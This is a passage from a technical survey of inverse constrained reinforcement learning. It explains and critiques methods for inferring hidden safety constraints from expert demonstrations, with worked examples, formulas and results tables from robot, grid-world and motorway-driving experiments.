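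1. Train the policy on the reward $r-\lambda(1-\zeta_\theta)$, adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the average cost within the budget.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Update the feasibility function with the gradient, using the expert's trajectories and the policy's.
4. Repeat step 3 up to ten times, reweighting the policy's trajectories each time, but stop early if the constraint has changed too much.
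5. Return to step 1.

Step 1 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. This step is by far the slowest, which is why step 4 makes repeated updates.

After the first of those updates, the recorded trajectories come from a policy that obeyed an older constraint. Importance weights correct for this. Each recorded step's weight $\omega$ is its current rating divided by its rating under the older constraint. A step whose rating has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 counts half as much, since an agent that obeyed the new constraint would take it less often. Weighting each step separately is an approximation that holds only while the constraint changes little. An exact correction would multiply the weights along the whole trajectory, but if every rating in a 1,000-step trajectory fell from 0.99 to 0.98, the product would be about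 0.00004 and the trajectory would contribute almost nothing.

Early stopping keeps the change small. The method estimates the KL divergence between the old and new policies in both directions, and halts the updates when the old-to-new estimate exceeds 10 or the new-to-old estimate exceeds 2.5. The old-to-new formula is worth checking before reimplementing the method, because the paper's derivation uses $\omega$ for both a ratio and its inverse. The paper gives an upper bound of $2\log\bar\omega$, where $\bar\omega$ is the average weight of a trajectory. If half the trajectories have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0.5, this bound is −0.58, but a KL divergence can't be negative. The correct value, $\log\bar\omega-\mathbb{E}[\log\omega]$, is 0.06 in this example and is just as easy to calculate.

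Finally, a regulariser subtracts $\delta\,|1-\zeta_\theta|$ for the expert's and the policy's trajectories alike. It favours ratings near 1 and therefore few prohibitions. The constant $\delta$ has to be below 1, as a step-by-step calculation shows. For a state that only the policy visits, the likelihood pushes the rating down with a strength of at least 1, so the regulariser can slow the fall but not stop it. If the expert and the policy both visit a state rated near 1, its rating starts to fall only when the policy goes there more than $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$ times as often as the expert. That is three times for $\delta=0.5$, used in the first two tests below, and four times for $\delta=0.6$, used in the third.

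The training loop departs from the theory in two ways. First, the gradient should be estimated from a maximum-entropy agent's trajectories, but step 1 produces a policy that keeps within a budget. With the lower bridge rated 0.5, the maximum-entropy agent crosses it on 79% of trips. A policy with a budget of 0.01 could cross on at most 2%, so its samples would provide little to push the rating lower. The two policies agree once every rating is close to 0 or 1. Second, the theory requires a bonus for randomness in the policy, but the published settings set this bonus to zero in every experiment.

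### A track and two simulated robots

The first experiments test whether an agent can learn to respect a limit that only the expert knows. The main measure is the reward the agent earns in the constrained version of each environment, where an episode ends at the first violation. The other measure is the number of violations per time step in the ordinary simulator.

| | Lap track | HalfCheetah | Ant |
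| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables, action variables | tile number, direction | 18, 6 | 113, 8 |
| Reward | 3 for each move onto a dollar tile | distance covered, in any direction | distance covered, in any direction |
| What the expert does | goes clockwise around the track | keeps its position at or above −3 | keeps its position at or above −3 |
| Demonstrations | 1 of 200 steps | 10 of 1,000 steps | 45 of 500 steps |
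| Random seeds | 5 | 10 | 10 |

On the lap track, the unconstrained agent steps back and forth over one dollar tile and earns more than an expert who completes laps. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. A ban on anticlockwise moves would prevent it, and a function of state and action can represent such a ban. Without a constraint, the two robots run backwards towards the forbidden region, because running backwards is easier for them than running forwards.

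Anwar and colleagues compare their method with two baselines. One is a plain classifier that is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's and then serves as the feasibility function. The other adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier's output becomes part of the reward, so the agent maximises $r+\log\zeta$. In the reported learning curves, their method and the GAIL variant reached the expert's level on all three tasks, while the plain classifier did much worse.

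The plain classifier's result had little to do with the constraint it learned. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) reran the original code on HalfCheetah and measured how well each learned forbidden region matched the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. The classifier and the original method scored about the same. The difference in reward came from the multiplier. In a state that the expert and the policy visit equally often, a classifier's best output is 0.5, so even perfect imitation incurs a cost of 0.5 per step. Because the budget was zero, the multiplier kept rising and the penalty far outweighed the reward. (According to the paper, the original method gives such states a rating of 0, which would be the highest possible cost. A rating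 near 1 fits the results better, because the regulariser pushes ratings towards 1.) When Peng and Billard counted only ratings below 0.2 as violations, the multiplier levelled off and the classifier earned as much reward as the original method.

The settings in the original paper are consistent with this diagnosis. Its table lists a budget of 0.0, although its text specifies a very small positive budget.

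The limit is also easy to learn for both robots because it is a single number. Zhang and colleagues gave a solver the form of the constraint, a limit on horizontal position, and a single demonstration. It returned −2.98 for HalfCheetah, against a true value of −3, and −2.05 for a similar Ant. The original experiments show that a network can pick out the one variable that matters from 18 or 113, but they are weak evidence that it can learn limits with complicated shapes.

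### Transfer to other bodies

In the second set of tests, Anwar and colleagues imposed the constraints learned from Ant on two new agents. One was an Ant with two legs disabled. The other was a point robot with a different reward, for travelling counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10. Because the point robot has no legs, they retrained the feasibility functions for it on the Ant's horizontal coordinates alone. Each test used five seeds.

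Only the agents with the method's constraint reached the expert's level. Agents with either baseline's constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent with no constraint.

The unconstrained point robot collects reward along its circle until it crosses −3 and the episode ends. An agent that hardly moves never crosses that line, but it collects almost no reward. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines forbade too many states and actions. A classifier learns whatever separates the expert from the policy, so it gives low ratings to places where the expert seldom went, whether or not they are forbidden. This does little harm to the original Ant because the expert's route stays open, but a robot that has to go around a circle also needs places where the expert seldom went.

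The multiplier may also have contributed. In the first tests, the GAIL variant added $\log\zeta$ to the reward. If $\zeta$ is 0.5 everywhere the agent goes, this subtracts the same 0.69 from every step, which doesn't change which behaviour is best when episodes have a fixed length. In the transfer tests, the same ratings became costs under a budget, and 0.5 per step far exceeds that budget. This would explain why the GAIL variant matched the expert on the original tasks and failed on the new ones. Peng and Billard did not rerun the transfer tests, so nobody has separated the two causes. Plotting the multiplier next to a map of the learned constraint would distinguish them.

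The ablations, all on HalfCheetah, removed importance weights, early stopping, or both, and varied the number of constraint updates per round. Removing either component reduced performance.

### How training goes wrong

The data become least informative when learning succeeds and the policy behaves like the expert. Expert and policy samples then fall on the same states and push their ratings in opposite directions, so small random differences determine the ratings. The clearest sign of this problem is that the network marks some of the expert's own states as forbidden.

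Peng and Billard call a related failure constraint forgetting. Once the policy avoids a forbidden region, new samples contain nothing from it, and later updates can erase what the network learned there. A greedy search can't forget this way because it never removes a prohibition. Peng and Billard observed forgetting in the original method, in a simulation where a point robot must get around an irregular obstacle. By iteration 18, the network had marked most of the forbidden area. By iteration 26, the policy had come close to the demonstrations, and part of the marked area had become permitted again. At iteration 30, the robot cut through it. In a training log, this failure appears as violations that fall and then return.

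Undertraining the policy causes a third problem. To save time, most implementations train the policy for only a limited number of steps before updating the constraint. If the partly trained policy visits states that don't help it earn reward, the network learns to forbid those states, and this extra constraint makes the next policy even worse.

Over-restriction and instability both appear in a later test with human demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation problems with hazards. They ran Anwar and colleagues' method with two groups of settings. The table compares the group with longer training to unconstrained PPO, giving average reward and safety cost over three seeds.

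| Task | PPO alone: reward, cost | Learned constraint: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach goals | 26.7, 57 | −0.5, 43 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 32.6, 409 | 8.2, 34 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 11.7, 432 | −15.8, 146 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | 0.7, 239 | 0.0, 203 | 7.5, 0 |

The constraint reduced the cost on every task, but never close to the human's zero, and it removed most or all of the reward each time. On the goal task, the standard deviation of the cost across seeds was 35, almost as large as the average. With the other group of settings, the agent failed in the opposite way on that task, earning 23.2, almost exactly what PPO earned without a constraint, at a cost of 63. Three seeds are few, but swings this large suggest that someone who doesn't know the true constraint would struggle to tell a good run from a bad one.

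The keyboard may be partly to blame. As with the joystick earlier, the learner can mistake clumsy steering for caution.

### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

The loop lowers the rating of everything the policy does, although most steps in an unsafe trajectory are harmless. A car that runs a red light may have driven well for the previous mile. Positive-unlabelled learning handles data of this kind, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Peng and Billard count the expert's states as positive, meaning permitted, and the policy's states as unlabelled.

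Their earlier method trains an ordinary classifier and then lowers the cut-off. Suppose the expert has visited a fraction $f$ of the permitted states, chosen at random. Then the probability that a state $s$ is among those the expert visited is

$$P(\text{visited}\mid s)=f\cdot P(\text{permitted}\mid s),$$

and a state is more likely permitted than not when the classifier's output exceeds $0.5f$ instead of 0.5. They treated the cut-off as a setting and used 0.2 or 0.3. With equal numbers of expert and policy samples, a cut-off of 0.2 means that a state counts as forbidden only if the policy visits it more than four times as often as the expert.

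Two additions deal with the failures above. A filter discards any policy trajectory that doesn't beat the demonstration from the same starting point, so a half-trained policy can't add prohibitions. A memory buffer stores the states that look most clearly forbidden in each round for reuse in every later round.

They tested the method on three tasks with five runs each. When a point robot had to circle between two walls or get around the irregular obstacle, their method matched the true regions better than the original method and led to fewer violations. Without the memory, its accuracy on the obstacle kept oscillating. The methods differed little on an Ant with the usual limit at −3.

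The random-visits assumption is hard to defend, because experts don't pick permitted states at random. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, replace it with a distance rule. In each round, the learner measures how far each of the policy's states is from the nearest demonstrated state, and treats those beyond a threshold $d_r$ as reliably forbidden. It then trains the network on these states, the stored ones and the demonstrations, and ignores the policy's states within the threshold.

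The rule can miss constrained states near the expert's path. If the expert passes 0.05 metres from an obstacle and $d_r$ is 0.12, the outer 0.07 metres of the obstacle would never be marked. The learner therefore also marks the unmarked state in each policy trajectory that is closest to those already marked. The filter keeps a trajectory if $(1-\delta)$ times its reward is at least the demonstration's, where $\delta$ here allows for an imperfect expert. This works for positive rewards, but with negative ones, such as minus the distance travelled, a larger $\delta$ lets more trajectories through when it should let fewer.

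Peng and Billard tested this version on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target around obstacles, with 4 demonstrations in two dimensions and 10 in three. Over ten runs, violations fell close to zero on both tasks. The learned regions were more accurate than those from the original method, which marked some demonstrated states as forbidden. Another test used a hidden limit on the arm's speed in each direction, with 30 demonstrations and eight runs. The new method had an IoU of 0.87 and broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 0.77 and 28.1% for the original. On HalfCheetah, it had the highest IoU of four methods and the second-lowest violation rate.

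A learned constraint can lead to few violations and still be inaccurate. In the three-dimensional task, the arm entered forbidden space on only 0.47% of steps. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it prohibited was truly forbidden; the rest was safe. This did no harm on the original task, but on another task it could block the best route, or every route. In a transfer test, the learned constraint kept the arm clear of four cups when the starting points and goals shifted, though this was a fairly small change.

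The results also depend on the threshold $d_r$. A low value forbids nearly everything the expert didn't visit, and a high one misses real obstacles. For HalfCheetah, Peng and Billard set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden. A designer who can't make such a guess has little basis for choosing a value. As in the 5×5 grid, several constraints fit the demonstrations, and the choice of $d_r$ determines which one is learned.

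### Shortening the loop

One way to shorten training is to avoid retraining the policy. When commands set velocities directly, as they can for a robot arm, a formula can adjust the planned motion to avoid whatever the network currently classifies as forbidden. Peng and Billard found that this cut training on the three-dimensional task from 13.4 minutes to 4.7, with similar accuracy and slightly fewer violations. The formula guarantees only that the arm obeys the learned constraint, which may itself be inaccurate.

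Hugessen and colleagues remove the search for the multiplier, as described earlier. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* tests their approach on a small driving robot whose known reward is speed and whose hidden rule is to stay in the right-hand lane. After 4 million simulated steps, with three seeds, the robot spent nearly twice as much time in its lane on a large loop as one trained on speed alone, though it still left the lane fairly often. Robots trained on a hand-designed reward or on a reward learned entirely from the expert kept to the lane better but barely moved. The best policy completed a few turns on a physical track without further training.

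Papadopoulos and Vouros use a classifier instead of learning a constraint. It predicts whether each state resembles the demonstrations, and where one doesn't, the method caps the agent's estimate of future reward at the estimate for a matched demonstrated state. On the circling task this gave a reward of 27.1 at a cost of 29, much better than the learned constraint in the table. Costs on the other three tasks were between 34 and 70, and the reward was slightly negative on two of them. Without a learned constraint, the designer also has nothing to inspect or to impose on another robot.

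Zhang and colleagues remove policy training from constraint learning, relying on the optimality conditions and model-generated trajectories described earlier, but training was still unstable when they imposed the conditions on whole trajectories. The training error became infinite or undefined on HalfCheetah and Ant, and reward collapsed on the other tasks. They had to apply the conditions to each step separately, which ignores how one step affects the next. The balance between the parts of the training objective must also be set for each environment.

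## Handling chance events and limits that allow some risk

Most of the methods so far assume that an action always has the same result. But cars skid and robots slip, so an expert may take a detour to avoid a risk even where nothing is forbidden. A learner that ignores chance can wrongly infer a constraint from that detour.

### Mistaking luck for choice

Suppose the short route to a goal on a grid crosses an icy cell, and each step earns a reward of −1. The short route takes 2 steps if the agent doesn't slip, but half the time it slips and needs 10 steps in total. A dry route always takes 5 steps. The ice is permitted, but the short route takes 6 steps on average, so a sensible expert usually takes the dry route.

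The trajectory-level maximum-entropy model predicts the opposite. When outcomes are random, its usual form weights each trajectory by $e^{r(\tau)}$ times the probability of the chance events along it. With $\beta=1$, the short route has a weight of $0.5e^{-2}+0.5e^{-10}$, about 0.068, and the dry route has $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067. The model therefore predicts that the expert crosses the ice on 91% of trips. Three dry trips in a row would have a probability of 0.0007, and forbidding the ice would make them about 1,350 times as likely, so the learner would wrongly infer that the ice is forbidden.

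The model is wrong because it assumes the expert can choose to avoid the slide. Trajectories with a slide have a low reward, so only about one crossing in 3,000 includes a slide in the model's distribution, compared with half of crossings on the real ice.

### Causal entropy

The remedy is to count only the randomness in the expert's own choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory into two parts, which, leaving out the starting state, are

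$$\underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{chance}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}} .$$

The second part, the causal entropy, measures how spread out the expert's choices are, given only what the expert knows when making them. Maximising both parts together adds what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls bonus entropy, which makes the agent favour unpredictable places. If an icy route and a dry route earn the same reward, but the icy route leads to either of two cells with equal probability, the bonus is $\ln 2$ and the model chooses the icy route two times out of three.

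Maximising only the causal entropy leads to the constrained soft Bellman equations. Let $W_C(s)$ be the set of actions that constraint $C$ permits in state $s$. Without discounting,

$$Q_C(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_C(s')],\qquad V_C(s)=\ln\!\!\sum_{a\in W_C(s)}\!\! e^{Q_C(s,a)},\qquad \pi_C(a|s)=e^{Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s)} .$$

The policy formula applies to permitted actions, and all others have probability zero. As in the deterministic method, the learner works backwards from the final time step. These equations average $V_C$ over the possible outcomes, whereas the trajectory-level model takes the logarithm of the average of $e^{V_C}$. The two models agree when outcomes are certain. When an action's possible outcomes differ in value, the trajectory-level model overestimates the action's value, because the logarithm of an average is then larger than the average of the logarithms.

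In the ice example, the short route now has a value of −6 and the dry route −5, so the model gives the dry route a 73% probability on each trip. Three dry trips are only 2.6 times as likely if the ice is forbidden as if it is allowed, which is weak evidence for a ban.

### Inferring how much risk the expert accepts

Chance can also make hard constraints impossible to satisfy. If any move can slip in any direction, every move made next to a pit has some chance of ending in it. Forbidding any chance of entering the pit leaves the neighbouring cells with no permitted action, so those cells must be forbidden too, and the ban spreads until no cell is permitted.

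In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry avoid this by allowing a small probability $\psi(x)$ of entering a dangerous state $x$ at each step:

$$P(s_{t+1}=x\mid s_t,a_t)\le\psi(x).$$

Setting $\psi(x)$ to 0 bans $x$ outright, and setting it to 1 leaves $x$ unrestricted. The learner sets $\psi(x)$ to the highest probability of entering $x$ that the expert accepted on any demonstrated step, whether or not the expert then entered it. If that value would leave some state without a permitted action, the learner raises it just enough to prevent this. A lower value would exclude a demonstration, and a higher value can never make the demonstrations more likely.

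The inferred threshold is the largest risk the expert took, which may be well below the largest risk the expert would accept. An expert who would tolerate a 20% risk but never had a reason to take more than 3% gets a threshold of 3%. One careless step by the expert also raises the threshold permanently. The threshold applies to each step separately, so an agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

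The search for constraints is still greedy. For each candidate, the learner calculates a ratio $F$, which starts at 1 at the final time step and follows

$$F_t(s)=\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,\Phi(s,a)\,e^{\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\ln F_{t+1}(s')]} .$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy under the constraints found so far, and $\Phi(s,a)$ is 1 if the candidate permits the action and 0 if it doesn't. The method selects the candidate with the smallest $F$ at the starting state, because adding a candidate divides the likelihood of each demonstration by its $F$. With random outcomes this is true only on average, since the exact ratio for one demonstration also depends on which states the expert happened to reach. A single backward pass computes both the policy and the ratios, so handling chance doesn't change how the computing time grows. It still grows with the cube of the number of states, which restricts the method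 to small worlds.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid with eight possible moves. Each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven directions. The results, described earlier, show that the method can find forbidden cells despite these slips, but the experiment didn't test the estimate of risk, because every cell had a fixed threshold of 25%. Away from the edges of the grid, a move has a 90% chance of entering its target cell and a 1.4% chance of slipping into any particular one of the other seven neighboring cells. Any threshold between those two would have permitted the same moves.

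### Extending causal entropy to continuous spaces

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of states with neural networks and need only a simulator. One network turns each state and action into a set of features $\phi(s,a)$, each between 0 and 1. The learned cost is a weighted sum of these, $c=\lambda\cdot\phi$. The method alternates between two steps:

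1. Train a policy to maximise $r-\lambda\cdot\phi$ plus a bonus for causal entropy.
2. Raise the weight of each feature that appears more often in the policy's trajectories than in the expert's, lower the weight of each feature that appears less often, and set any negative weight to zero. Update the feature network in the same direction.

The proof that the procedure converges covers small, discrete problems but not the neural network version. All the experiments use a budget of zero. The published objective has a sign error that makes the limit stricter as the budget grows, so it needs correcting before it is used with a positive budget.

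Their grid experiment varied the probability that the environment would ignore the agent's action and move it to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability rose, the causal method earned slightly less reward and committed slightly more violations, averaged over five seeds. Two methods based on ordinary entropy, including that of Anwar and colleagues, did well at low randomness but got worse as it increased. In a later version of the paper, Baert and colleagues added the integer-programming approach of Chou and colleagues. It recovered the true constraints every time in the deterministic grid but never when outcomes were random, because a route that could have earned more with good luck is then no longer proof of a constraint.

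Baert and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots and on a driving task built from recordings of German motorways, with a hidden limit on either speed or the distance to other cars. It beat the ordinary-entropy methods by a large margin on the driving task, which they attribute to the unpredictability of traffic. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the method also did better on four of the five robots. Their movements are deterministic, so the type of entropy makes no difference there, and some of the advantage must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the initial training of the feature network to compress and reconstruct the data. Without this step, the share of time steps with a violation rose from 0.2% to 22% on the Swimmer robot. An experiment that changed only the type of entropy would show how much it contributes to the driving results.

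The weight on entropy also needs careful tuning. On Swimmer, violations rose from 0.2% to 33% of steps when the weight was ten times smaller, and to 12% when it was ten times larger.

### Learning a limit on average cost

A limit on average cost is another way to allow some risk. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn such a limit by keeping every policy they have trained in a set $\Pi$. With $J(\pi,f)$ again standing for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, they alternate between

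$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;J(\pi,c)\le\alpha,$$

$$c^*=\arg\max_c\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,c)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;J(\pi_E,c)\le\alpha .$$

The first step finds the best policy within the budget and adds it to $\Pi$. The second step raises the lowest cost among the policies in $\Pi$ as far as possible while keeping the expert within the budget. Policies that earn more reward than the expert are pushed over the budget, until only the expert's behaviour is left.

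In the loose planks example, the expert crosses the lower bridge on one trip in ten, and the budget is 0.1. At first nothing has a cost, so the learner always crosses the lower bridge. If costs must lie between 0 and 1, the second step gives the lower bridge a cost of 1 and the upper bridge a cost of 0, so the expert's average cost is exactly 0.1. The next policy can then cross the lower bridge on one trip in ten, as the expert does, without exceeding the budget.

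Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation reproduces the expert's behaviour if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. The proof uses a cost function that is always available, which is the reward rescaled so that the expert uses the whole budget. This cost function only rules out earning more than the expert and gives no information about what is dangerous, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method finds the true constraint.

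In practice, minimising over every past policy is difficult, so they use a weighted mixture of past policies, $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, and minimise

$$L(c)=-J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)+w\,\max\!\big(0,\;J(\pi_E,c)-\alpha\big),$$

where $w$ is a fixed penalty weight. The first term raises the cost of past policies, and the second lowers the expert's cost only when it is over budget. Reversing the signs would make the expert's own behaviour expensive. (In his doctoral thesis, Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, gives the same objective, but one of the gradient formulas has the learner's policy where the expert's should be.) The mixture gives more weight to policies and trajectories that look unlike the expert's. The change gives up the convergence guarantee, but past policies still help with stability. When the learner used only its latest policy, training on one grid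 went round in circles.

#### Choosing the budget

The designer chooses the budget in advance. In principle any positive budget works, because the learner can scale the costs to match. But Gaurav and colleagues limit costs to between 0 and 1, which prevents scaling up. Suppose the budget for the planks is 0.5. If the lower bridge had a cost of 1 and the upper one 0, the agent could cross the lower bridge half the time. To match the expert, the learner has to give the upper bridge a cost of 0.44, although it is perfectly safe. In their experiments on two grids, raising the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 likewise spread high costs over more cells and made the learned constraint less accurate.

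The budget of 0.99 was meant to rule out any cell with a cost of 1. This works for an agent that always takes the same route, but an agent that chooses its route at random could enter such a cell on 99% of trips and stay within the budget.

#### Results

The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true cost functions, averaged over five seeds. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

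| Environment | Gaurav and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | GAIL variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CartPole, stay on the right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CartPole, stay near the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The new method was the most accurate everywhere, but it trained for many more steps, and more tuning might have improved the baselines. A more accurate constraint didn't always produce more expert-like behaviour. On HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the states the expert visited more closely.

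A little randomness reduced the error on Grid A, which fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, then rose to 0.03 at 30% and returned to 0.08 at 50%. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that occasional slips take the agent to more states, which gives the learner more to compare, while frequent slips make the demonstrations too noisy.

They also applied the method to about 100 recorded trajectories of real motorway driving and learned a limit on speed and the distance to the car in front. At 72 km/h, all three methods required a gap of roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars. Near 144 km/h, their method required 125 to 150 metres and the others 160 to 180. The other methods also assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in. Nobody knows the drivers' true limit, so the methods' errors can't be measured. Drivers in light traffic also leave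 large gaps without following any rule.

A second data set contained about 1,000 lane changes with no other cars nearby. The learned constraint allowed the car to move only towards the target lane when it was far away, and in both directions when it was close. The baselines produced no sensible constraints. However, drivers who want to reach a lane will steer towards it even without a constraint, so the learned constraint may reflect the drivers' goal more than any prohibition.

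### Average cost and the probability of a high cost

An average can hide a rare disaster or a frequent small violation. A probabilistic limit instead restricts how often a trajectory may go over the budget. Gaurav writes the two as

$$\mathbb{E}[c(\tau)]\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(c(\tau)\le\alpha\big)\ge\delta .$$

Suppose the budget is 3 and $\delta$ is 90%. Each of the two policies below can produce two trajectories.

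| | Usual trajectory | Other trajectory | Average cost | Trips within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | cost 2 (80% of trips) | cost 6 (20%) | 2.8 | 80% |
| Policy B | cost 2 (95% of trips) | cost 50 (5%) | 4.4 | 95% |

Policy A satisfies the average limit but breaks the probabilistic one. Policy B does the reverse. The probabilistic limit doesn't measure how far a bad trip goes over, so policy B would still satisfy it if its bad trips had a cost of 5,000 each.

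Gaurav shows that a strict enough limit on the average cost also guarantees a probabilistic limit. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most $(1-\delta)\alpha$ is enough if costs are never negative. Here that limit is 0.3, which is far stricter than necessary, since policy B meets the probabilistic limit with an average of 4.4. Gaurav therefore also proposes learning the probabilistic limit directly, using a similar method that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the constraint.

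### When the learner is wrong about chance

Causal entropy helps only if the learner uses the correct probabilities for chance events. Suppose the learner in the ice example assumes that the agent slides 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The short route then seems to take 2.8 steps on average, so the learner predicts that the expert will use it on 90% of trips. Three dry trips then make a ban look about 1,000 times as likely as no ban. This error is nearly as bad as the trajectory-level model's.

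A learner that overestimates the chance of an accident can miss real constraints. If the ice is forbidden and slides are rare, a learner that believes slides are common will explain the demonstrator's detour as ordinary caution. Pessimism about the dynamics makes an agent more careful when it plans, but it can make a learner infer fewer constraints. A designer who is unsure of the odds should run the inference with the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, and treat a constraint as well supported only if it appears in both results.

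The dynamics can also change between training and deployment, which is the subject of *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* by Xu and Liu (2024). Suppose an expert walks along the edge of a pit on the grid where 10% of moves slip, accepting a 1.4% risk at each step. If 30% of moves slip in the new environment, the same path carries a risk of 4.3% per step. An agent whose model uses the new slip rate can apply the old threshold and stay a cell further away, but one whose model still uses 10% will take about three times the risk the expert accepted. Planning for the worst plausible slip rate guards against this but reduces the reward somewhat. It doesn't guard against changes in the reward function, which Gaurav notes that earlier work on robust constraint learning leaves out.

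### Choosing a type of limit

A hard limit suits harms that must never happen, if the agent can reliably avoid them. When random slips make some risk unavoidable, a per-step risk threshold like the one McPherson and colleagues use still bans deliberately entering a forbidden state, without ruling out every move near it.

An average-cost limit suits quantities that add up and can offset one another, such as energy use or wear on a machine. It is a poor choice for collisions, because nine safe trips don't make up for a crash on the tenth. A probabilistic limit suits cases where each trip either succeeds or fails, such as a delivery robot that must get home before its battery runs out. If some failures are much worse than others, the designer should add a separate limit on the worst ones.

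Demonstrations rarely determine how much risk a constraint should allow. An expert who breaks a rule on 3% of trips still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips without a violation, so 100 such trips can't rule out a tolerance just below 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a tolerance of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trips without a violation. For rare harms, the designer will usually have to set the acceptable risk from knowledge of the harm itself.

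## Learning when the reward is unknown or the experts differ

Most of the methods so far assume that the learner knows the reward and that all the experts share it. In practice, demonstrations often come from people with different goals, and those goals may not have been recorded. Varied goals help the learner because they lead the experts to show more of what is permitted. But constraints are harder to infer when the rewards are unknown, because a detour is evidence of a constraint only if the direct route would have earned the expert more reward.

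### Several tasks under one constraint

Kim and colleagues study the case where $K$ tasks take place in the same environment, the learner knows the reward $r^k$ for each, and one constraint applies to them all. They treat learning as a game. One player trains a policy $\pi^k$ for each task, and the other picks the cost function that makes those policies look worst compared with the experts:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

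The tasks share the cost function, but each has its own multiplier, so the proof that a single penalty may be unable to explain two tasks doesn't apply.

With only one task, the learner in the game tends to forbid everything the expert didn't visit, as maximum-likelihood inference does. In the multi-task version, the learner considers only cost functions under which every expert stays within the budget. For example, someone fetching plates shows that the floor in front of the cupboard is permitted, so the learner can't forbid it just because the person washing up never goes there.

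For a single task, Kim and colleagues set the budget to the expert's own cost and prove a guarantee. Suppose the true cost function $c^*$ is among the candidates, each step costs between −1 and 1, and the task lasts $T$ steps. Then at least one of the cost functions chosen during training leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T .$$

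Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how much better it would have done per step by choosing the best single cost function in every round. It approaches zero as the rounds go on. The reward part holds because the expert's policy always satisfies the budget, so the best policy within the budget earns at least as much. The safety part holds because the constraint player could have chosen $c^*$ in every round. If the trained policies were much more dangerous than the expert, doing so would have scored much better than its actual choices, and the regret would be large. The guarantee is useful only if the expert is safe, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal. The theorem doesn't identify which round gives the good policy, but the bound holds for the average over rounds, so a policy picked at random from those rounds also satisfies it on average.

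A second theorem covers new tasks, provided they come from the same distribution as the observed ones. With 1,000 candidate cost functions, one step of the proof requires about 530 observed tasks to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every surviving candidate would accept at least 90% of new experts. A tighter calculation, which uses the fact that the surviving candidates accept every expert seen so far, reduces the requirement to 94 tasks.

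Recovering the cost function everywhere is even more demanding. Kim and colleagues' condition requires a distinct, optimal expert for every state-action pair, each using up the whole budget. A 10×10 grid with four actions would need 400 experts. In a discounted problem, even that would leave the cost ambiguous, because potential shaping changes the cost of every policy by the same amount. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a red herring, since an agent needs the constraint only where pursuing its reward will take it. That is reasonable as long as future tasks resemble the old ones.

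Kim and colleagues' first experiments use a single task and the simulated Ant robot, with a hidden limit on either its speed or its position. The learner received 20 demonstrations and the form of the limit, so it had to find only one number. After ten rounds, the error averaged over three seeds was 0.006 for the speed limit of 0.75 and 0.000 for the position limit. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method, which estimates the constraint only once, had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. Kim and colleagues' method had a speed error of 0.249 after its first round, so its advantage for the speed limit seems to come from repeating the comparison.

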